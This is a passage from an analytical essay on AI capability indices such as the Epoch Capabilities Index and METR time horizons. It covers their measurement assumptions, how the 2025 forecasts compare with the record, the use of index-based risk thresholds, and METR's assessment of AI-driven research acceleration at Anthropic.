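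He also tested how well different summaries predict a benchmark not used to make them. He used four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work as targets and predicted each from the other 11.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

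The average predicts much better than timing and scale, so it contains information about models that their age doesn't provide. This is probably the best evidence that a single index is useful for comparing models released around the same time. The three factors add a small further gain, which was clearly above zero for three of the four benchmarks. The gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those were less accurate overall.

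Parallel analysis supported one factor, yet three factors predicted slightly better. Zhu explains that in a sample of 96, the second component needed a variance of at least 1.57 to pass the parallel analysis but had only 0.91. A dimension too small to pass, such as the difference between mathematics and coding in the four-test example, can still help with prediction.

If models have a common ability that has improved over time, removing the effect of date removes part of that ability along with any coincidental trends. The adjusted scores suit a buyer choosing between current models. Someone studying progress over a decade needs the unadjusted scores, but can't conclude from their correlations that improving one skill would improve the rest.

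### Separate scores for separate abilities

Calculating a separate index for each field keeps more of the information. For the mathematics and software versions of the ECI, Epoch AI estimates each model's ability using only benchmarks in that field, and requires results on at least two of them. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

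In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher in mathematics than in software. That gap is three times its general lead over Claude Fable 5.1, so the field matters more than the overall ranking when choosing between the two models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the reverse in Claude models, which in most generations did better at software than their general index predicts. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

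This profile shows each model's results in one field relative to its own overall level, so general progress can't explain it. The profile supports Burnham's explanation for Claudiness, that developers' priorities shape what their models are good at.

The specialised indexes can't show whether mathematics or software has improved faster, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They also take their benchmark slopes from the general index, so a test of purely mathematical skill would tend to have a shallow slope and count for little, even in the mathematics index. A cybersecurity version, which needed 34 extra benchmarks, starts from a separate fit.

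ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", gives each model a profile of 18 dimensions, including attention, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Its creators chose the dimensions in advance from psychological research, so the profile doesn't depend on which factors appear in the scores. A language model rated how much of each dimension 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks require, on a scale starting at 0. ADeLe's creators checked a sample of these ratings against human judgments. In most fields of knowledge, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

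A model's score on a dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, when those questions don't demand a higher level on any other dimension. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of the old ones, whereas it can in the ECI. Predictions based on the ratings of whether a model would answer a question correctly were about as accurate as those of other methods or more accurate, and their advantage was larger on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

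The method can misattribute failures when a model's abilities are uneven. Suppose a question requires level 4 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model has ability 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail because it knows too little natural science. But the method counts this as a failure in formal sciences, because the question's requirement is highest there, and leaves the question out of the natural sciences score.

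The ratings also stop at level 5, which the best models have passed on every dimension, and the questions involve only text. Profiles exist for 21 models, none of them Claude. Even with complete data, ADeLe wouldn't rank two models that each lead on some dimensions, because a ranking would need weights for the 18 scores, and those weights would again be exchange rates between abilities.

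## Trends and forecasts read from an index

Plotting AI progress over several years requires a single series of numbers. An index such as the ECI provides one because it compares models that never took the same tests. The rate of progress is then the number of index points gained per unit of time. That rate is informative only if a point near the bottom of the scale represents as much capability as a point near the top.

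Suppose an index gives the best models of five successive years the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. The pace doubles halfway through, from one point a year to two. Halving every distance above 2 changes the values to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which show steady progress. Both versions rank the five models identically, so someone who trusts only the order has no reason to believe that progress accelerated.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* treats a change in the slope of the index's trend as faster or slower progress, but adds that other things people care about need not scale linearly with the index.

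### The case against a y-axis for capability

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure of AI capability has a unit that stays the same along the scale. A chart of progress depends on two inferences, one from the scores to whatever the tests measure, and another from what the tests measure to the capability people care about. Both inferences can be loose if the claim is only about which model is better. For example, a model that does better on coding tests is probably the better programmer. Claims about how much better a model is need both inferences to be nearly exact. Even a constant unit, such as the one for running speed, doesn't guarantee this. Faster footballers are better, other things being equal, but equal increases in speed don't produce equal increases in footballing ability.

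In the ECI, the first inference depends on the assumed S-curve, which was hard to distinguish from a straight line in Ho and colleagues' data. The essay also reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, so a chart of ranks would look much like a chart of the ECI. But ranks are a bad measure of the pace of progress, because a developer can make them rise faster by splitting one improvement into several releases.

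Human impressions give a rough check on the intervals, and the early version of the scale did badly on it. It put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for early models unreliable. The essay argues instead that the fitted intervals come from the assumed curve, so they were never likely to match anyone's sense of progress. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. But Epoch AI says equal steps should in theory be equally impressive, and the mismatch is evidence against that reading, at least for the older models.

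### The reply from conjoint measurement

Additive conjoint measurement, a theory Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out in 1964, offers a way to answer this argument. It applies to outcomes that depend on two things at once, such as a model's ability and a test's difficulty. Under certain conditions, the order of the outcomes is enough to determine the sizes of the gaps between levels of each.

Suppose the five yearly models take two tests with the same S-curve and a slope of 1. The easy test has a difficulty of 3 and the hard test has a difficulty of 5.

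| Year | Index | Rescaled index | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 95% | 73% |

The year 0 model scores 5% on the easy test, and the year 2 model scores 5% on the hard one, so the gain in ability between them equals the difference in difficulty between the tests. The gain from year 2 to year 3 equals the same difference, because the year 2 model scores 27% on the easy test and the year 3 model scores 27% on the hard one. The gain from year 3 to year 4 does too, with a matching score of 73%. The three gains are therefore equal. The first took two years and the others took one year each, so the pace of improvement doubled after year 2.

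A single shift can't reproduce this pattern on the rescaled index, because the hard test would be 2 points harder than the easy one in the first comparison and 1 point harder in the other two. Keeping the rescaled values would require giving the two tests curves of different shapes. The argument assumes that both tests have curves of the same shape, but it doesn't matter what that shape is.

Real scores may not depend only on ability minus difficulty, and conjoint measurement includes conditions for checking whether they do. One is that the tests have the same order of difficulty for every model. Another, called double cancellation, involves three models, P, Q and R, and an easy, a medium and a hard test. If P does at least as well on the medium test as Q does on the easy one, and Q does at least as well on the hard test as R does on the medium one, then P must do at least as well on the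 hard test as R does on the easy one. This follows from writing each comparison as an inequality in ability minus difficulty and adding the two. If the order of the scores meets all the conditions and there are enough tests of different difficulties, that order determines the ability scale except for its origin and unit, which makes it an interval scale.

The Rasch model is the version of item response theory closest to this ideal. It gives every question the same slope, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, just as a 100-point Elo lead means the same odds against any opponent.

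Joel Michell, a psychologist who doubts that mental tests measure quantities at all, pointed out that if people's answers contained no randomness, everyone would pass each question below their ability and fail each one above it. The results would then give only an order. If an interval scale disappears as the test gets more precise, it may never have been an interval scale. The essay answers that a smooth curve contains more information than a sharp threshold, so replacing the curve with a threshold loses data rather than adding precision. This answer works only if the randomness belongs to the ability itself and is not just measurement error.

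The objection is more practical for an index that treats each benchmark as a single question. A benchmark's curve depends largely on how its creators spread the difficulty of its tasks, and different teams have no reason to do this the same way.

### How far the ECI meets the condition

The ECI doesn't meet the Rasch condition that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every model, because each of its benchmarks has its own slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same fitted difficulty, but WeirdML's shallower slope makes it easier than ARC-AGI for models below that level and harder for models above it. One extra ECI point raises a model's odds of success by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI.

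The scale can still have determinate intervals if all the benchmarks share one curve, shifted and stretched by different amounts. Epoch AI assumes that they do and that the curve is the standard logistic. If the builders assume only that scores rise with ability, they get Mokken scaling, which recovers only the order of the models. How much the ECI can show about the pace of progress therefore depends on an assumption that Ho and colleagues could barely test with their scores.

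A stricter index could use only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. It would include fewer benchmarks and have more gaps in its data, but a gain in points could be read clearly as a change in the log-odds of completing benchmark tasks. Readers would still need a second inference, from success on those tasks to capability. A model whose odds of solving programming problems have doubled isn't twice as good at programming, and there may be no fact about how much better it is.

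Over a short stretch of the scale, any smooth rescaling is close to a straight line, so it changes all the gaps between scores there by about the same factor. Comparing the sizes of the last two steps at the frontier is therefore safer than comparing progress around GPT-4's level with progress around GPT-5's.

### The 2025 forecasts

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that were the most capable when released. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a capability of 4.4 units, or about 192 on the ECI scale. They called this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend, such as growth in computing power or the use of AI to help with research.

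When the line was allowed one bend, the bend fell in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that had been set for an acceleration.

A simulation tested whether this method could detect a real change. The simulated models' ability suddenly started to rise faster, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, and the whole procedure was run on scores generated from these values. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when the noise rose from half to four times the usual level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

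The procedure also detected accelerations in simulated data that had none, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, a detection multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% prior probability to no more than about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a warning that calls for other evidence. METR's time horizons provide such evidence for the 2024 bend. Their doubling time fell from about seven months to four at around the same time, which means they began doubling about 1.75 times as fast.

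### The forecast and the record

A year later, we can compare the forecast with Epoch AI's published values. The line reaches 4.4 in October 2028 after three years at 0.55, so it started from about 2.75 in October 2025. By early November 2026 it should have risen by another 0.6, to 3.35. With the anchor models' abilities on the older scale, 1.81 and 2.65, the forecast in ECI points is

130 + 20 × (3.35 − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 167

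Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. The confidence interval for the slope gives a range of about 164 to 170, though individual models' scores also vary around the trend.

The conversion is approximate. The ability of 2.65 belongs to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Epoch AI anchored the ECI at medium effort. If the ability at medium effort were 0.05 units lower, the forecast would be about 169. Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, mainly to estimate uncertainty better, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Published values also shift between editions of the index. Together these differences could account for several of the seven points, so the forecast was probably too low, but nobody can say by exactly how much.

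The forecast was too low because it used a rate of 13 points a year, which averaged the fast period after the 2024 bend with the slower one before it. The record rose about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and about 19 a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, so no new acceleration is needed to explain the miss. Using the slope after the bend from the same starting point would have given about 170. Ho and colleagues had seen the same problem in their own test. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 was too low for the following year, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. They chose that date as close to the worst case.

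Traders came closer with more recent data. In April 2026, the odds on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* made 170–175 the most likely range, at 28%, with another 45% on scores of 175 or more. A fitted scale is awkward to bet on because the meaning of its scores can change. If Epoch AI changes it, the market's rules say that the person who settles the market may adjust the scores to keep them comparable.

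The choice of slope matters more over longer periods. The original forecast implies an ECI of about 192 in October 2028, while the pace since GPT-5 would take the record to about 211. The 19-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026, this time by testing predictions instead of looking for a bend. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures. The simplest was a straight line. Three others were a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time. The remaining four were a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

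Epoch AI fit each curve to the data up to a certain release, predicted the following six months, and measured the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. This favors curves that forecast well over ones that only fit past data. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between record-setting models day by day, so that several releases close together aren't mistaken for faster progress.

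Three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the "reasoning" label covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power when the models are used.

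On each of the three measures, however, several other accelerating curves also did well. For METR's data, these curves imply very different futures. If the logarithm of the time horizon follows two straight lines, the time horizon now doubles at a new constant rate. If the logarithm grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking. A hyperbola means the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular day. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate, so a forecaster has to choose among these curves on other grounds, such as a theory of what drives progress.

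The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, so the other three measures may overstate how far the acceleration extends beyond those fields.

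*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a less favourable explanation for the agreement among the three. Around 2024, testers released many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, all strengths of reasoning models. As these benchmarks entered the ECI, the ability it measures may have shifted towards those strengths. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep when the fit does not penalise large parameters.

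METR's test suite also combines two kinds of task. About the easiest quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. A long project resembles a chain of short steps that all have to succeed. On a 20-step project, raising a model's reliability on each step from 90% to 95% raises its overall success rate from 12% to 36%. The same improvement therefore raises the score much more on long tasks than on short ones. Progress on METR's suite sped up at about the point where models could already do the short tasks, so the time horizons and the ECI could both have started rising faster for the same reason.

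The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a statistical fit that worked properly would also produce steeper slopes. An S-curve with the right slope already corrects for a benchmark that separates models sharply. Most of the available scores come from models near an ECI of 150, so much easier or harder benchmarks may have shallow fitted slopes because they lack informative results. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join, so it is consistent with the essay's account, but it is equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanations. A better test would need benchmarks that can separate models on both sides of 2024, and Epoch AI names the shortage of these as its main limitation.

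The ECI and the time horizons therefore shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence for an acceleration. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses them that way, citing the ECI's acceleration to support its finding that growth in time horizons rose from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year. The agreement rules out an error found only in one group's data, but not a change in testing habits that affected both.

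### Converting index points into task lengths

Index points are abstract, so people often translate them into time horizons. Ho and colleagues' conversion, in minutes of skilled human work, is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The index's R² of 0.85 on held-out models was higher than that of most single benchmarks. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks that shared at least five models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high correlation is easier to get with so few. The comparison favours the index, although any two measures that rise steadily from year to year will correlate well.

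In this formula, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI estimated about 5 points per doubling when it launched the ECI. The trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon growing by a factor of 7.6 each year.

The same progress can appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential on another because the charts use different units. The essay on y-axes attributes the exponential to people rather than AI, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, and different people's times for the same task differ by multiples, not by fixed numbers of minutes. On METR's suite, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to completing about six more percentage points of the tasks.

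Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is about 1.3 doublings, which seems a more sensible description of an update to an existing model than the difference in minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that 426-minute difference would represent more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

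Equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, an early reasoning model, about 46. Models crossed the flat stretch between those two releases, so the logarithmic chart probably makes progress in that period look too fast compared with later progress.

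Growth rates are more robust than time horizons. METR's analysis treats the time each task takes people as known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every time horizon by 2.3 moves all the points on a logarithmic chart up equally, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, however, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, since METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

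### Extrapolated hours and measured hours

Converting the index into a time horizon in hours magnifies any error in it. Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 corresponds to an ability of about 3.66 on the older scale, for which the formula gives 124 hours. Starting from the same value for GPT-5 and using Epoch AI's rule of 5 points per doubling gives 84 hours. The two index forecasts for October 2028, 192 and 211, imply time horizons that differ by a factor of about 19.

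METR's measurements are much lower than either estimate for Fable 5.2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. The tasks were new and harder than before, so this isn't a clean test of the formula. But the formula was derived from models up to about GPT-5's level, and it seems to overestimate time horizons at the current frontier. An overestimate by a factor of 4.6 equals about 10 ECI points.

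The gap is wider for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their models' success at tasks inside the companies. His measure was the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the ECI estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of roughly 12 minutes.

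Part of this discrepancy comes from the conversion. Naam's 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours is about as long as the longest 50% time horizon that METR measured two months later, although a model's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% one. The rest probably comes from the tasks. A benchmark needs clear instructions and an answer that someone can mark, while much of a researcher's work has neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks. A time horizon derived from an index is therefore best treated as a prediction about tasks like METR's, and estimating how much of a job a model can do requires separate data.

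Forecasters nevertheless base large conclusions on changes in these slopes. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the corresponding figure for the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Before METR's estimate, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up near 1.3 times would be much weaker grounds for such a revision.

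So far, growth in the time horizons themselves hasn't slowed. Kinniment and colleagues found that they double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. That matches the rate in *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

The November update also includes METR's own index, the MCI. Rates of improvement on the MCI and the ECI can't be compared directly, because the two indices use different units. The ratio of a later rate to an earlier one doesn't depend on the unit, so it can be used to check the indices against each other. If equal steps on each index represent equal gains in the same ability, both should give the same figure for how many times faster models improved in 2026 than in 2024.

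## Risk thresholds and limits set on an index

A company or government that wants to halt AI development at some level of danger has to choose what to measure. A capability index is an obvious candidate because it gives every model a number. The limit could apply to the level of the index, such as an ECI of 180, or to its growth, such as twice the historical rate. A limit on the level can miss a dangerous strength in one area because weaknesses in other areas offset it in the index.

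### What a limit on an average permits

Suppose an index is the plain average of ten domains, each scored from 0 to 1, and one of the domains is hacking. A model with a perfect hacking score and zero in the other nine domains has an average of exactly 0.1, so it complies with a limit of 0.1 on the index, even though that limit looks strict. More generally, a limit T on a weighted average allows a score as high as T/w in a domain with weight w. To guarantee a hacking score of no more than 0.5, the limit would have to be 0.05, which would also block a harmless model that scored 0.06 in every domain.

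A geometric mean makes the problem worse, because a model with nine perfect scores and one zero gets a 0 and stays under any limit. Fourati preferred stricter means because weak faculties hold a mind back, but danger depends on the strong ones. A power mean with a large p works better for risk limits, since it approaches the highest single score as p grows. With p = 10, the perfect hacker in the example gets 0.79 instead of 0.1.

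Real models are less lopsided. Their abilities mostly rise together, so a limit on an index does reduce the risk from any one ability. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation r between the index and the dangerous ability. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average model and follow a joint normal distribution, then among models with an index value of x, the dangerous ability averages rx with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

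With r = 0.9 and a limit of x = 1, a model at the limit has an expected dangerous ability of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the danger level is 1.5, it is 0.6, or 1.38 standard deviations, above the expected value, and the model has about an 8% chance of exceeding it.

| Correlation with the index | Chance that a model at index 1 exceeds danger level 1.5 | Index limit that would reduce the chance to 1% |
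|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13% | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | Under 0.1% | 1.18 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a limit strict enough to reduce the risk to 1% would block the average model. Even 0.9, the median correlation between the ECI and single benchmarks, is probably too high, because correlations across several years of releases overstate how strongly abilities correlate among current models. The risk also grows with the number of models released. If twelve developers each release a model at the limit, and the models' deviations from the trend are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one exceeds the danger level.

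These figures describe models trained for general use. They don't apply to a model trained specifically to hack, because such training breaks the correlation. Epoch AI's warning that the ECI may underrate highly specialised models matters more for a risk threshold than for a leaderboard.

### Separate limits and early triggers

If each hazard has its own limit, a low score on one can't offset a high score on another, because a model fails if it exceeds any limit. This approach needs a good test for every hazard, and more tests mean more false alarms. If five tests each flag 5% of safe models by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, 23% of safe models will fail at least one. Separate limits also can't cover a hazard that nobody has thought to test for.

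A general index can help with this as a trigger for closer testing. The earlier example had a correlation of 0.9 and a danger level of 1.5. Across all models in that example, not just those at the limit, a ban above an index value of 1 would miss 8% of the dangerous models, and 61% of the models it blocked would be below the danger level. If a value of 0.5 triggered hazard tests instead, testers would have to examine 31% of all models, but fewer than 1% of the dangerous ones would go untested. Errors in the index would then lead to unnecessary tests more often than to unnecessary bans, and the trigger can be low because an extra test is a small burden.

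An index for one field, such as the cybersecurity version of the ECI, falls between a general index and a single hazard test. Epoch AI fits the Cyber ECI separately, so a model's strength in mathematics or reading doesn't enter directly. Within the field, though, strength in one skill can still offset weakness in another. A model that is poor at analysing old software but excellent at writing working attacks could get a moderate score, even though the attacks might be what a regulator is worried about.

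The gap between closed and open-weight models on such an index is also useful for policy. A company can restrict access to a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level on the Cyber ECI while the best open-weight model is 8 points behind. If open-weight models gain 12 points a year, defenders have about eight months to prepare. The gap on the general index is a poor substitute because open-weight models could be well behind overall but only 4 points behind on the Cyber ECI, which would leave four months.

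### A threshold on the rate of progress

The most consequential use of an index in a threshold so far concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing risks from its models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

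The company measures progress with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the construction. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and uses item response theory to put them on one scale with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public parts, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with public ECI values. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two joined straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

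This ratio is more robust than the scores themselves because it would stay the same if the weak link to the public data shifted or stretched all of Anthropic's scores. But it requires the unit to be constant along the scale.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating the acceleration inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR examined, including about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR did not itself test the unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR dated models Anthropic never released by when most employees got access. This places each of them on the timeline at the point when it could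 have started helping with research.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If we read the interval as a probability distribution for the true ratio, the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 40%, accounting only for statistical noise. The index is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up, but it can't establish whether the rate of progress has doubled.

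When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The lower figure presumably depends more on the weak link between internal and public benchmarks, because other companies' models have few results on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

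METR judges, from more than the AECI alone, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AECI progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the historical rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Some estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times in informal polls, to which METR gave little weight.

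Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for its data analysis. It notes that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

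### Expected and observed progress

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", which seems right because the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than the 0.03 difference between 1.97 and 2.

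METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had said in its stock-market prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version of 10 November 2026, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

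The policy allows this, since either observation or expectation is enough. Expectations are included for a good reason: a change in slope can take months to detect, and by then the models responsible may have been helping to build their successors for some time. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to verify than a score. Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence that METR could not describe publicly, so readers have to trust the company about when it expects to cross the threshold.

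Doubling the rate of progress also implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra explains that capability depends on computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If computing power supplies a third to a half of the usual growth and doesn't speed up, efficiency has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times because of the uncertainty. Improving efficiency requires both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra's estimate for today is around 10, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The estimate depends on these assumptions and may be far off. If it is roughly right, a threshold of 2 on the index is a late warning of automation, because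 researchers' productivity would have risen several times over before the index reached 2.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

An index can provide evidence for the first condition of Anthropic's threshold, but the second concerns the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that the acceleration METR found came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which has little to do with AI doing research. The public ECI's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models show no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of 2. On this reading, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

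This explanation fits the all-developer ratio of 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period, including its models would raise the earlier slope and lower the ratio. The explanation is also simple, because nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 break to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. METR's 80% estimate contradicts it, but that estimate rests partly on redacted evidence. The two accounts can be combined. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that several factors started the acceleration and that AI is now the main reason it continues. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) likewise attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, and a larger part to AI labour.

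Further AECI scores might not settle the dispute. If a new training method caused a one-time change of pace, the slope should stay at its new level, as OpenAI's did. But a steady slope is also compatible with a growing contribution from AI, because AI might only be making up for new ideas becoming harder to find. A slope that kept rising would be better evidence for automation, provided that other inputs weren't also growing faster.

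*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with several alternative trend lines. dprkay suspects that the trend jumped at Claude Mythos, which belongs to a larger class of model than the earlier Opus models, and then accelerated moderately. A jump can easily be mistaken for a change in slope. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and a much larger model adds 8 points at once, the index gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, and gains 15 again the next year.

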